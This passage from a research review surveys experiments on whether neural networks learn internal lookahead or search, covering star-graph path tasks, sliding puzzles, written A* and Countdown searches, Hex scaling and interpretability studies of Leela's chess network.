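A network can score above 0 by luck. If it guesses on 100 test graphs with two branches, it has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 right. Xu and colleagues required a result that guessing would produce at most 0.001% of the time. Guessing has a 0.0016% chance of getting at least 71 right and a 0.0006% chance of getting at least 72 right, so the threshold is 72 correct answers, or a skill of 0.44. With ten branches, the threshold is 26 correct answers, or a skill of 0.18. The open models and the small transformer had 2,048 test graphs, so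 about 55% accuracy is enough with two branches. Xu and colleagues credited a model with a given depth if it passed the threshold for at least one number of branches.

### Ceilings at three, five and seven

The table shows how many of the five branch counts each network learned at each depth. A dash means Xu and colleagues report no training at that depth.

| Network | Training graphs | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
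|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In almost every entry, skill is near 1 or 0. Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many weights as the small transformer but reached the same depth. The best fine-tuned models got only two steps further.

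Xu and colleagues also tried enlarging the small transformer, with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads and four times the width, but no version learned depth 4. Some of the larger versions did worse at depth 3. This is evidence against the conjecture that larger networks are more likely to learn such procedures, at least when the training problems and feedback stay the same.

The exact ceilings are less certain than they appear in the table. Qwen 3-32B learned depth 5 with four and five branches but not with two or three, and Qwen 3-8B learned depth 4 with ten branches but not with two. Fewer branches should not make the task harder, so some of these failures may be due to chance differences between training runs. If so, the ceiling is the depth at which success becomes rare, and more runs might raise it.

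GPT-5.4 was not trained on the task. Without examples, its average skill was 0.96 at depth 3, 0.86 at depth 4, 0.46 at depth 5 and 0.19 at depth 6. Three solved examples in the prompt raised its skill to 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. By the significance test, its ceiling was depth 5 without examples and depth 7 with them.

The limit of five is probably too low. At depth 6 without examples, GPT-5.4 had a positive skill for every number of branches, but each score was based on only 100 test graphs and fell short of its threshold. Together, the scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. GPT-5.4's performance declines gradually as depth increases, whereas the fine-tuned models go from nearly perfect to guessing when depth increases by one.

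### Learning in two stages

The training curves help explain the sudden failures. In the first stage, a network learns to name any neighbour of the start, and its accuracy rises to 1/k. This takes longer when there are more branches. In the second stage, accuracy on new graphs either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/k. In its failed runs, the small transformer memorised individual graphs, so its performance kept improving on the training graphs but not on new ones.

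The small transformer failed differently with ten branches. Its skill at depth 3 was −0.04, an accuracy of about 6%, so it never completed the first stage. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity for handling many links. The language models all completed the first stage and failed only in the second, so their large size helped much more with breadth than with depth.

The number of points in the graph can't explain the depth failures. GPT-4o learned graphs with ten branches of depth 3, which have 31 points, but failed on graphs with two branches of depth 6, which have only 13.

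To examine how the small transformer solved depth 3, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the final position, which produces the answer, attended to each link. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to links progressively closer to the start. Networks that failed didn't show this pattern. With two branches, the network attended equally to the correct and the wrong branch. Backtracking from the goal isn't needed there, since a network can follow one branch and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the goal.

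This suggests that the network works back from the goal, much like the tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed. The evidence is weaker than theirs, because attention patterns show where a network gathers information but not whether that information determines its answer. Working back from the goal does not involve comparing routes, so the ceiling is a limit on how many dependent steps a network learns to carry out in one forward pass, not specifically on search.

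### Working at depths that training could not teach

Xu and colleagues then tested each model, trained at the greatest depth it could learn, on deeper graphs. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at depth 5, still performed better than chance at depth 8. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as reaching four steps beyond its training depth, which would be depth 9, but give 8 as the overall maximum. Yet both models had learned nothing when trained directly at depth 6.

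The difference is in what the feedback can reward. A model that begins training at depth 6 has to assemble the entire trace before its score improves. If it can trace back only three links, it still has to guess, so the feedback doesn't reinforce that ability or help it add a fourth link. Hubinger and colleagues described this reachability problem in 2019. A model trained at depth 5 has already overcome it, and at test time only has to repeat the same kind of step a few more times. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models can do this because they learned to handle graph-like structures from ordinary text.

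The models' mistakes on deeper graphs fit this account. Many wrong answers were on the correct branch but too far along it, like answering 8 instead of 3 in the example. A model that traces back from the goal but runs out of steps would make this kind of error. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes and never appeared in models still in the first stage. They can also push accuracy below that of guessing, since a guesser names a neighbour of the start.

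### Teaching the steps

To check that the task itself wasn't too hard, Xu and colleagues trained the networks to write out the trace from the goal, such as "2, 8, 3", before answering. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates, even at depth 20, and solved nearly every graph. The small transformer also learned most graph shapes, but failed completely on a few with many branches.

Written steps help the network by giving it feedback on every step and letting it use a new forward pass for each one. Xu and colleagues separated these effects by first training the small transformer to write the full trace, then removing points from the required output one at a time, starting with the earliest, until only the final answer remained. At depth 3, the required output would shrink from "2, 8, 3" to "8, 3" and then to "3". After each removal, the network had to carry out one more step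 internally.

With two branches, this produced skills of at least 0.99 at depths 4, 5 and 6. The same design never got beyond depth 3 when trained on final answers alone. Eight layers are therefore enough for at least six internal steps, and the earlier attempts at depths 4 to 6 failed because training did not find the procedure. The method failed at depth 7. With three or more branches, it got no further than depth 3, so the small network's capacity was probably also a limit there.

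### Discovery, execution and curricula

Execution is the ability to carry out a procedure in one forward pass. Discovery is the ability of training to find that procedure in the first place. Separating the two largely resolves an apparent conflict between three sets of results:

- Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed at every depth, but the shortest branches in their main tests had a depth of 4. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at that depth and succeeded only at 3.
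- Xu and colleagues' networks discovered procedures of three to five steps from final answers alone. Some of them could then execute more steps than they had been able to discover.
- Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network handled lookaheads of up to 20. Its training included every shorter lookahead, so it never had to discover a long procedure all at once.

The studies also differ in their training data. Saparov and colleagues kept generating new graphs, while Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer repeatedly on the same 100,000 graphs, which makes memorising easier. But the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In his 2025 paper, Frydenlund trained networks on 100 million new star graphs of a single shape, and they still failed at depth 4 with only two branches. The comparison isn't exact, however, because the training of these networks included the Clever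 Hans shortcut.

A mathematical argument also supports the importance of easy problems. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a network follows a chain of lookups. Half of the lookup tables are in the prompt, and the network must learn the other half during training. For example, a prompt might contain the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, followed by the question "When does John play?" To answer, the network must have learned during training that a quarterback plays football.

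A transformer needs only log₂ n + 1 layers to follow n such pairs of lookups, or four layers for eight pairs. But Wang and colleagues studied a broad class of learning methods that serves as a standard model of how neural networks learn. They proved that if every training problem has the full length n, these methods need either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with n. If training also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the requirement grows only polynomially, whether the shorter chains come first or all the lengths are mixed from the start.

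The last point supports the idea that Saparov and colleagues' mixture of lookaheads acted as a hidden curriculum, even though the graphs weren't ordered by difficulty. The proof doesn't apply directly to star graphs, which should be easier to learn because they have no hidden tables and use the same operation at every step. But the experiments also show short procedures making longer ones learnable.

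Increasing the lookahead a task requires makes simple heuristics less useful, but on its own it can also leave the model with no easier steps to learn first. When this happened on star graphs, the small transformer memorised training examples.

### How firm the ceiling is

Xu and colleagues used a single family of graphs, chosen because it offers no partial clues. Most real problems do offer them, as in chess, where a player who looks two moves ahead plays better than one who looks one move ahead, so training can reward each improvement. Training on problems with partial clues may produce longer internal procedures than training on star graphs, or it may produce better heuristics instead.

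The language models also had little training on the task. The 32-billion-weight Qwen models made one pass through 2,000 graphs, and GPT-4o trained on only 100. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would raise the ceiling much, partly because performance dropped so abruptly with depth. The abrupt drop isn't strong evidence, since networks that learn in sudden jumps look like failures until the jump happens. Saparov and colleagues' successful runs also spent a long time on a plateau. Xu and colleagues add that more data didn't overcome the limits of the open models, but concede that they can't rule out an effect.

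GPT-5.4's result is the hardest to interpret. Its developer doesn't offer fine-tuning for it, so its ceiling of seven comes from a different test than GPT-4o's ceiling of five. GPT-5.4 saw only three examples, which are enough to show a model what kind of answer to give but leave it little chance to learn a new procedure. Its score therefore mostly measures how well it applies what it learned in its original training, which probably included many kinds of problems at many depths. It is unknown how deep a procedure GPT-5.4 could discover from final answers alone.

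## Sliding puzzles and number puzzles with the search written out

Unlike star graphs, sliding puzzles give a network partial clues, because the board shows how far each tile is from its proper place. The best-known version, the 15-puzzle, has 15 numbered tiles and a blank square on a 4×4 board. The player slides tiles into the blank until the numbers are in order.

### Countable positions and reversible moves

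A sliding puzzle with n squares has n!/2 solvable positions, which is 360 for a 2×3 board, 181,440 for 3×3 and about ten trillion for 4×4. A program can list every position on the smaller boards and find the shortest solution from each, so an experimenter can train a network only on problems that need, say, exactly four moves.

In a sliding puzzle, the player can undo any move, so a mistake only adds extra moves, whereas in Sokoban it can make the level unsolvable. An agent with enough moves can therefore solve sliding puzzles by moving aimlessly, so short solutions are better evidence of planning than a high success rate.

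### A puzzle with 120 positions

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, used a sliding puzzle small enough that they could examine every position. The board is 2×3, and the blank can rest only in the middle column. The agent has three moves: V swaps the blank with the tile above or below it, L rotates the three tiles in the left half, and R rotates the three tiles in the right half.

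```
start      after V

2 . 1      2 3 1
4 3 5      4 . 5
```

Five tiles have 120 possible orders and the blank has two possible squares, which gives 240 boards. Only half of these, 120, can be reached from any given start.

Each problem has a start position and a target position. Hu and colleagues trained two single-layer transformers with about 14,000 weights each, one on targets four moves away and the other on targets six moves away. Both started from random weights and learned by reinforcement learning. On each attempt, a model could make up to 12 moves and received a reward of 1 if it reached the target and 0 otherwise. Training used 500 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each per round.

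These settings let the networks learn without easier problems. An untrained network chooses each of the three moves about equally often. If there is one shortest route of four moves, a random attempt has a 1 in 81 chance of following it, so 1,024 attempts should include about 13 successes. If the shortest route has six moves, they should still include one or two. Longer routes add a few more successes.

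Hu and colleagues measured the success rate, which rose quickly and then slowly, and how often different situations led to the same behaviour. They treated two decision points as equivalent if the network gave the same probabilities to every continuation, and calculated

R = 1 − (number of distinct classes) / (number of decision points).

R started close to 1 because an untrained network treats all positions alike. It fell as the networks learned to tell positions apart, then rose again as solutions to different problems merged into shared routes. By the end of training, R was about 0.93 for four-move problems and 0.84 for six-move problems.

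This measure of behaviour can't distinguish search from lookup in a table. Renaming the tiles doesn't change which moves solve a problem, so all the four-move problems together have at most 3⁴ = 81 solutions of that length. A network that had learned which sequence produces which rearrangement could solve unfamiliar problems without comparing routes. Hu and colleagues also found similar learning curves in a system with no neural network, only a table of adjustable probabilities for moving between 800 points. The sliding-puzzle results come from a single seed, and the researchers did not probe the activations for plans.

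### More pictures, more scrambles

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, replaced the numbers with pieces of a photograph and varied how many photographs an agent saw in training. The table gives the millions of steps that three standard kinds of agent needed to reach 80% success. PPO and SAC are model-free, while DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions.

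| Agent | 3×3, 1 photo | 3×3, 5 photos | 3×3, 10 photos | 4×4, 1 photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.75 | 7.80 | 9.73 | 24.46 |
| SAC | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 | 8.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 2.26 |

Training on more photographs slowed learning, and even agents trained on 100 photographs solved almost no puzzles with new ones. In Sokoban, by contrast, training on more levels improved results on new levels. A new photograph changes only how the puzzle looks, so the same moves still solve it. Because adding photographs doesn't make a shared rule for choosing moves fail, the result is not a good test of Hubinger and colleagues' argument that diverse tasks favour search.

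The study also shows that success rates can mislead when moves are reversible. When PPO first solved 100 puzzles in a row, it took an average of 214 moves per puzzle, while the shortest solutions average 22. After 10 million training steps, PPO took 31 and DreamerV3 took 23. Better heuristics could explain the improvement as well as planning could. De Oliveira and colleagues used linear probes to read the tiles' current positions, but not to read future moves.

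Neural solvers for the 15-puzzle usually rely on a separate search algorithm. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, scrambled a solved board with random moves and trained a network to guess the last move from the resulting position. Undoing the guessed moves one by one leads back to the solved board. The search algorithm is beam search, which keeps the k most promising move sequences at each step.

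Takano trained a solver on 100 million scrambles, 1% as many examples as an earlier solver, DeepCubeA, used. The two solvers also learn in different ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Every scramble was 80 moves long, the most needed to solve any position of the 15-puzzle. Takano did not vary this length, but each scramble passes through positions one, two and three moves from the goal, which gives the training a built-in curriculum.

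The network solved all 500 test puzzles even with k = 1, when the program simply follows the network's best guess. With k = 65,536, every solution was as short as possible. The outside search therefore shortened the solutions but wasn't needed to solve the puzzles. The experiment does not show how the network chose its moves.

Today's language models can write out a complete solution to a 4×4 sliding puzzle. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models without tools on puzzles whose shortest solutions had 10 to 60 moves. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle. Their solutions became less efficient as the puzzles required more moves. On 40-move puzzles, the shortest solution was on average 54% to 63% as long as theirs. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56% of the puzzles of up to 40 moves.

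Every test puzzle had a shortest solution in which each move brought a tile closer to its place. The models therefore never had to move a tile farther from its place, which ordinary sliding puzzles often require. Cheng and Ling scored only the finished lists of moves and say that their measures don't identify an internal mechanism.

### Learning from the transcript of A*

Some researchers train networks to write out the steps of a search. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) ran the A\* algorithm on mazes and Sokoban levels and recorded each step as text. In a maze, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the square at position (0, 1) to the list of candidates, one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line marks a square the algorithm has finished examining. The solution comes after the recorded steps.

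Some transformers trained on search transcripts with solutions, and others trained on solutions alone. In mazes, networks that wrote out the search did better than answer-only networks five to ten times their size, even with a tenth of the training examples. The answer-only networks caught up only when the training set was large and varied enough. In Sokoban the differences were smaller. The table shows the percentage of 200 new levels that each network solved in the fewest possible moves.

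| Weights | Answer only | With A* transcript | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 86.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | 90.0 | 93.2 | – |
| 757 million | 92.2 | – | – |

To make Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues had the smallest transcript-writing network solve each training level 32 times. If any transcripts were shorter than the original and still ended in a shortest solution, they trained the network on the shortest of these transcripts. After three rounds, its searches were 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

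The shorter transcripts suggest that the network took over some work that A* had written out. It may have been looking ahead internally, or it may have learned a better heuristic for choosing which position to examine next. Lehnert and colleagues did not analyse the activations to find out which.

### Countdown

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With four numbers, there are 6 possible pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, with 4 operations for each pair, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences.

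In one example, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. A direct solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The written search tries 31 operations, including several dead ends, before it finds 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

"Stream of Search" compares two networks of 250 million weights, each trained on half a million number puzzles. One was trained only on direct solutions, and the other on written-out searches by 12 simple programs, which reached the target only 57% of the time. The network trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the one trained on direct solutions, even though its training data contained fewer correct solutions.

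Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search-writing network further by rewarding or reusing its successful searches. After this training, the network solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, though another of the 12 strategies might have been enough to solve many of these. The network also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, which is better evidence that it had learned something new.

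The text records which operations the network tries, but Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that the programs used to rank their options. The network therefore has to choose promising operations within its forward passes, so even a fully written search depends on an internal heuristic.

### Written search and direct answers at equal cost

A network that writes a long search uses much more computation than one that writes a short answer. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, corrected for this by letting the direct network try many times. It succeeded if any attempt was right. The cost of writing T tokens is

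cost = aT + bT(T + 1)/2,

where a and b depend on the network's size. The second term arises because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. For the 17-million-weight network used in Countdown, one search of 4,096 tokens costs as much as about eleven answers of 512 tokens, even though it is only eight times as long.

With equal compute, networks that answered directly did better on Countdown, while networks that wrote out their search did better on hard Sudoku boards. The Sudoku networks had 38 million weights, and the boards had only about 20 of their 81 squares filled in.

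One of several reasons Qin and colleagues give for the difference is that imitation limits a network to the quality of the search it copies. The program behind the Countdown transcripts solved 57% of the problems, and the network trained on them solved 51% of 200 new ones. Increasing that network from 3 million to 144 million weights did not improve its results, while direct networks improved with size. The Sudoku program solved nearly every board, and larger networks did better on Sudoku with both methods.

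Another reason is solution length. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 squares to fill. When Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems, the advantage of direct answers shrank and sometimes reversed. Starting with about ten more Sudoku squares filled in narrowed the advantage of written search for the larger of two networks, but the result for the smaller one was unclear. This supports the idea that problems with longer solutions favour search, at least when the network can write it down.

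The third reason is the most relevant to internal search. Qin and colleagues left the last step out of the Countdown transcripts, so the network had to look one step ahead without writing it out. It then solved 124 of the 200 problems instead of 102. Writing out every step evidently made the network less efficient. However, the result is evidence for only one step of internal lookahead.

The comparison gives direct answers an advantage because an outside checker picks out the correct attempt. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common Countdown answer instead of using the checker, the direct network did about as well as with a single attempt. Its success therefore depended on a simple external search, in which the network proposed answers and the checker tested them.

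On Countdown, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the network that wrote out its search from 51% to nearly 70%, higher than the program it had copied, and made its searches less like that program's. The network that answered directly improved to just over 40% correct on its first answers, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped little.

### Written steps and internal computation

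These experiments show that transformers can generate options, recognise failures and return to earlier positions when they write down their progress. As with the written searches on graphs, this is weak evidence that the same networks could search within one forward pass.

A network that writes out a search may not use it to produce the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with half a billion weights on A* transcripts for 30×30 mazes. The networks often wrote an invalid transcript and then gave a correct route. Networks trained on transcripts swapped between mazes, so that each described the wrong maze, did about as well as networks trained on correct transcripts, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Part of the benefit of writing out a search may come from the extra forward passes that any long text provides.

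This objection applies more to Searchformer than to Countdown. Searchformer writes its solution after the transcript and could in principle work it out without using the transcript. In Countdown, the solution is part of the search text, so a network can't succeed with an irrelevant transcript.

Networks may also revise answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that answer multiple-choice questions after a series of internal steps. In 32% of cases, the model's leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps, then changed, and the new answer became the final one. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases. The paper concludes that the revisions caused the improvement, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the questions that prompted revisions may have differed from the rest.

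A network's internal method can be simpler than the text it writes suggests. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on written Sudoku solutions. They found that it organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, and that individual neurons in its last layer detect when a particular square has only one possible digit left. These neurons then make the network more likely to choose that digit. This part of the network fills in forced squares by rule and does not compare alternatives.

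## Chess and Hex networks

In chess and Hex, a player has to consider the opponent's replies, and there are far too many positions for a program to list. Some researchers have measured how playing strength grows with network size and training, and others have looked for representations of future moves inside networks that already play well, but very few have done both.

### Trading training for search in Hex

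Hex players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a network plays against itself with the help of a tree search written by programmers. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network can learn from it.

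The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Jones compared the snapshots by Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points until play was close to perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of their games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

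Jones also varied how many positions the search examined per move after training, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about fifteen. For example, a network that needed to examine 150 positions per move would need only about ten after ten times as much training. This trade-off continues until the search examines a single position, at which point the network plays on its own.

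As with MuZero, this doesn't show whether the trained network relies on better heuristics or does its own search. Strength rose smoothly with both compute and board size. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might mean an agent had found a key insight. The smooth rise is only weak evidence against a sudden switch from heuristics to search. The rated agents all used a 64-position search, which could hide the benefit of a short internal one. Enlarging the board also adds options per move and makes games longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate lookahead.

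Jones points out that the two-thirds figure matches a very simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps more compute just gives an agent more strategies to pick from, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling with both network size and compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

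### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search program from play. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. During play, the network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and a simple program picks the move with the highest score. The program therefore compares immediate moves outside the network, but any deeper lookahead has to happen inside it.

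The table compares their three networks with other chess players. The comparison is rough because the networks trained in different ways, and because AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, also receive the earlier moves of the game as input.

| Player | Search program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
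| 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5 |
| 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, move network only | No | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, move network only | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

Against people on the website Lichess, the largest network reached a fast-game rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

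The amount of training data also mattered. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, fitting their training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 or a million games, the overfitting stopped and accuracy rose at every network size. But as in Sokoban, more games means more examples of the same kind of problem, which could improve heuristics as easily as search.

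Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while keeping the number of weights fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. The four-layer network's low score suggests that some of the differences are due to chance. The large gain at eight layers is consistent with the network needing many steps in sequence, but depth can also help a network that doesn't search.

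### Why strong play does not settle the question

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the networks can't have memorised the answers. But they could have used heuristics, which also work in new positions. For example, a network could learn to recognise a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and learn that such moves tend to win, without working out what follows. Stockfish searched to produce the training estimates, but the network received only the resulting numbers. Solving a long puzzle doesn't require planning the whole solution either, because the network receives the new position after each reply and has to find only one move at a time.

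Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced checkmate the same value, 100%, however many moves the checkmate would take. This feedback did not teach the networks which win was quickest, and in winning positions they sometimes switched aimlessly between plans. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects some help from Stockfish in finishing won games.

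### A move two turns ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can look for a future move in the activations of the square where the piece will land. The researchers used the network without its search program.

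Each player's turn counts as one move. In one puzzle, White's first move puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and the third move, White's rook to h4, is checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only those where looking ahead seemed necessary. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, assigned a probability above 10% to any of the player's correct moves. They also required Leela to assign each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, and the weak network to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the third move was predictable. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

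For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the best move for Leela but hardly affected the weak network's choice. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any other square, excluding the first move's square and the changed square, averaged 0.55. In later layers, patching the first move's square had the largest effect.

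One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the weight between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading the square where a rook would land on the third move, or did the same for a knight or bishop, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network could still represent the third move itself and lost only information about what the piece would do from its new square. The drop is therefore evidence that the network evaluates the future move as well as storing it.

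Finally, they trained probes to predict where the third move would land, given Leela's first move. Accuracy peaked at 92%, compared with 15% for the same probes on an untrained network. Accuracy was this high partly because the puzzles were selected to have one clear continuation that Leela could find.

These tests are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own next move when choosing the current one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. Most effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the first move's square. Such puzzles made up 53% of the original set but only 17% of the selected one. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test for search.

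### Seven moves and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead. For the seventh move it was low but still higher than for an untrained network, so seven moves seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

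Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. A future move's square mattered most when the player's previous move and the opponent's reply had shared a square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and hardly at all when the reply and the future move shared one. The pattern was similar for the third, fifth and seventh moves, and the same head in layer 12 contributed in all three cases. Cruz concludes that the network reuses a general mechanism. It can do this within one forward pass because an attention head processes every square at once.

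To test whether Leela evaluates alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave about equal probability to two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Leela's choice between the lines therefore depends partly on their later moves, which is closer to search than anything in the earlier study.

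This account is incomplete for the opponent's moves. Probes could read them, but patching the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares played no other part in the line. Cruz also says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned "sacrifice the knight, then checkmate with the rook" as a single pattern, and its activations on the rook's square would still affect its output.

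In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of parallel computation in a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into features and listed the 100 that most affected each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average. The overlap was 1.6% in positions where the network scored one move much higher than the other and 8.4% where the scores were close. However, the network's output layer scores each move from its start and end squares, so some of this separation follows from the design.

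Lin and colleagues also traced a mistake in which the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a cautious pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns, which played no part in the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

### Correct moves that later layers discard

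Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that this kind of mistake is common. They applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They switched off what every layer after a chosen one adds, passed the result to the output layer, and read off the move the network would have played at that depth. In some cases, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end.

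An intermediate layer could solve a forgotten puzzle by chance. To check, Sandmann and colleagues selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles by nearly the same rules as the earlier study and repeated its tests. Patching again showed that the third move's square was unusually important. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network thus represented the winning line, which had some influence on its output, but it played a different move.

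The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured how much each layer's choices would change properties such as the safety of the player's king, and found that late layers put more weight on safety than earlier ones.

They then steered the activations at the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

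This is evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but steering does more than restore correct answers that the network had overridden. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. By these figures, those puzzles make up nearly half of the 519 gained. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making the network bolder would help even where there was no correct answer to recover. The last layer is also useful overall, since removing it lowers the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

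Leela's network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the right answer, so poorly chosen feedback doesn't explain the mistakes. The researchers think a preference suited to ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it is wrong.

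A circuit found on solved puzzles can therefore contribute to a decision, but it may not determine the decision elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues had good reason to study only puzzles that Leela solved, but that selection excluded cases where heuristics overrode look-ahead. To predict behaviour, researchers would also have to know which heuristics compete with the circuit and when they override it. A wrong move also doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead, so an experiment that only counts solved problems could miss planning that the network carries out and then overrides.

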